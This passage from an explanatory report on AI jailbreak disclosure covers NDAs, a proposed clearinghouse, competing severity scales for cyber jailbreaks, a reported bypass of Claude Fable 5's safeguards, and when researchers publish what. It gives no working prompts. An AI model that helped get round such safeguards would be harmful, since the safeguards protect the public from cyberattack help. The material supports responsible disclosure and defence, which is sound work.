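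These reasons justify keeping prompts and harmful replies secret, possibly for years, but not stopping a researcher from saying, after the repair, that a weakness existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow a high-level account after a repair or a reasonable delay. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected companies. Anthropic's cyber channel already allows publication and warnings to other developers, so the company evidently considers such terms workable for at least one dangerous subject.

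Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the companies' silence, because a record that a company knew of a danger could help people who later sue it. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would limit liability for mass harm from AI, and later backed away from that position. This shows OpenAI cared about liability, but an understaffed safety team would explain an unanswered email equally well.

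Their longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent organisation between researchers and companies. It would check reporters' identities, accept jailbreaks all year and grade them by one public standard. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a company-financed fund, and release figures on how many jailbreaks it received and how long fixes took.

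CERT/CC's record suggests that the coordination could work, but a clearinghouse for jailbreaks would have its own problems. It would store working attacks on every major model, making it an obvious target for thieves. It would depend on funding from the companies whose weaknesses it graded. Its identity checks would deter people who want to stay anonymous, and only 3 of the 12 existing systems let them do so. Companies could also choose not to take part.

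The companies already have a more limited arrangement, an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses with each other. It was brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, and it covers the Forum's members. It does not help outside researchers who want to publish. The Forum's *Publications* page dates the announcement to March 2025 and a progress update to February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

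### Two scales for severity

A developer with 50 reports has to decide which to handle first, and a researcher who thinks her finding is urgent needs a way to make that case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies grade jailbreaks by private rules, so one developer may treat a report as top priority while another barely reacts. Software security has a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one too, because they will never be fully solved and people therefore have to set priorities.

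Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026 and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, in Tom's Hardware, describes that framework in detail. Both cover only jailbreaks that obtain help with cyberattacks.

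| | Anthropic's draft (CJS) | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains over existing tools | Up to 4, for expert-level output or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0 for nothing new, 3 for about what a model without safeguards could do |
| How many kinds of attack it helps | 0 if it works on a single software flaw | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
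| How easily someone can use it | Higher if it takes less effort and less skill with AI | 0 if an expert has to steer it, 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| How easily someone can find it | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | 0 if it takes great expense or special access, 3 if anyone can look it up |
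| Final rating | CJS-0 (informational), then low, medium, high and critical | Low to critical |

Under CJS, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader can then raise the level but not lower it, for example because nobody can fix the weakness soon, or because a narrow technique has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the final grade is CJS-0.

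The baseline for that gain changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could do so. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, since every scanner detects the flaw. The Forum also uses a moving baseline, and stresses that a zero rating doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. It is collecting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

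In Anthropic's draft, publishing a jailbreak can raise its score. Researchers can use this to judge their own releases. Describing the technique in a paper makes it easier to find, and including a script also makes it easier to use.

Unlike those two scales, the score from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI, depends partly on how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and averages 80% fidelity. The formula gives up to 2.5 points for companies, 1.5 for models and 3 each for subjects and fidelity, so this jailbreak scores 1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95 out of 10.

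If the jailbreak worked on only one of the ten models, its score would fall to about 5.05. The formula has no term for what the attacker could already do without the jailbreak, so a jailbreak that produces useless text on every chatbot could score higher than one that gives real help on a single model. A coordinator could use 0DIN's score to decide whom to notify and one of the other two scales to decide how urgently.

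### Who decides how serious a bypass is? The case of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access over national security concerns, and Anthropic disabled the model, according to *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (Satter, 2026). The model stayed offline for about three weeks.

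Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that less capable models, including one that anyone can download, could find the same security holes. Techzine agreed with Anthropic but admitted it knew very little about the specifics. The government hadn't published an analysis that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic compared the results of the bypass with what other models could already do. An official could reasonably worry more about what else the bypass might obtain from a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Techzine's comparison with weaker models answers Anthropic's question but not the official's, which would require people with access to the model to try the bypass on many harder tasks.

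Quartz (2026) reported that after the government lifted its restrictions, Anthropic said the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and announced its work on a shared scale. The draft scale measures severity against existing tools, as Anthropic had done in the dispute. If the disputed bypass only let the model find what other models find, it would rate CJS-0. The principle is sensible, but Anthropic wrote the test, and it supports the view Anthropic took when its own model was offline.

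The Forum's framework has broader backing than Anthropic's draft because OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, was not among the partners on that draft. But it is still a scale that developers wrote to grade their own products, and Techzine doubts that Chinese developers would adopt any American scheme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to report each time it did so in its published statistics. Such an appeal would not bind a government, but it would give officials an assessment from someone other than the developer.

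### What to publish at each stage

Before notifying the developer, the researcher publishes nothing about the weakness except, if she wants proof of priority, a hash of her evidence. She reads the terms of each channel before sending anything, because submitting a report under an NDA may bind her to secrecy permanently. She also stops testing once she has enough evidence, because asking for harmful outputs violates most developers' usage rules, and promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

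In her first message to the developer, the researcher proposes a publication date. During the embargo before that date, she can say publicly that she has reported a weakness in a chatbot, without naming the product or describing the method. A shorter embargo makes sense when other people could easily find the same weakness. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting its tests, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. If someone else posts the weakness she reported before she publishes, she can warn the public immediately, but she needn't add details that the post lacks.

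If the developer never answers, the researcher takes the report to CERT/CC. Once the disclosure date passes, she can publish the claim, the general kind of weakness and the dates of her messages. She should still hold back the working prompt, because reading a jailbreak gives a chatbot's users no protection, whereas the owners of a faulty login program can switch it off or replace it once they know the details.

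After the fix, the researcher publishes the claim, the general method, the dates, and the success rates before and after. In the parcel-scam example, the rate fell from 42 of 200 to 4 of 200, which shows readers that the fix is partial. She keeps the prompt private while it still works on other companies' models. If she plans to submit to a conference that expects authors to notify the developer first, she has to allow for the embargo in her schedule.

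**When no fix is possible.** For an open-weight model, the researcher still tells the developer, who can improve the next version, and also tells the main companies that host the model. She gives the hosts a few weeks to add their own filters. Then she publishes the claim, the general kind of weakness and advice on detecting it, so that smaller organisations that run the model can protect themselves. If the same jailbreak also works on a company's private model, she waits for that company to fix it before publishing anything that would help someone rebuild the jailbreak.
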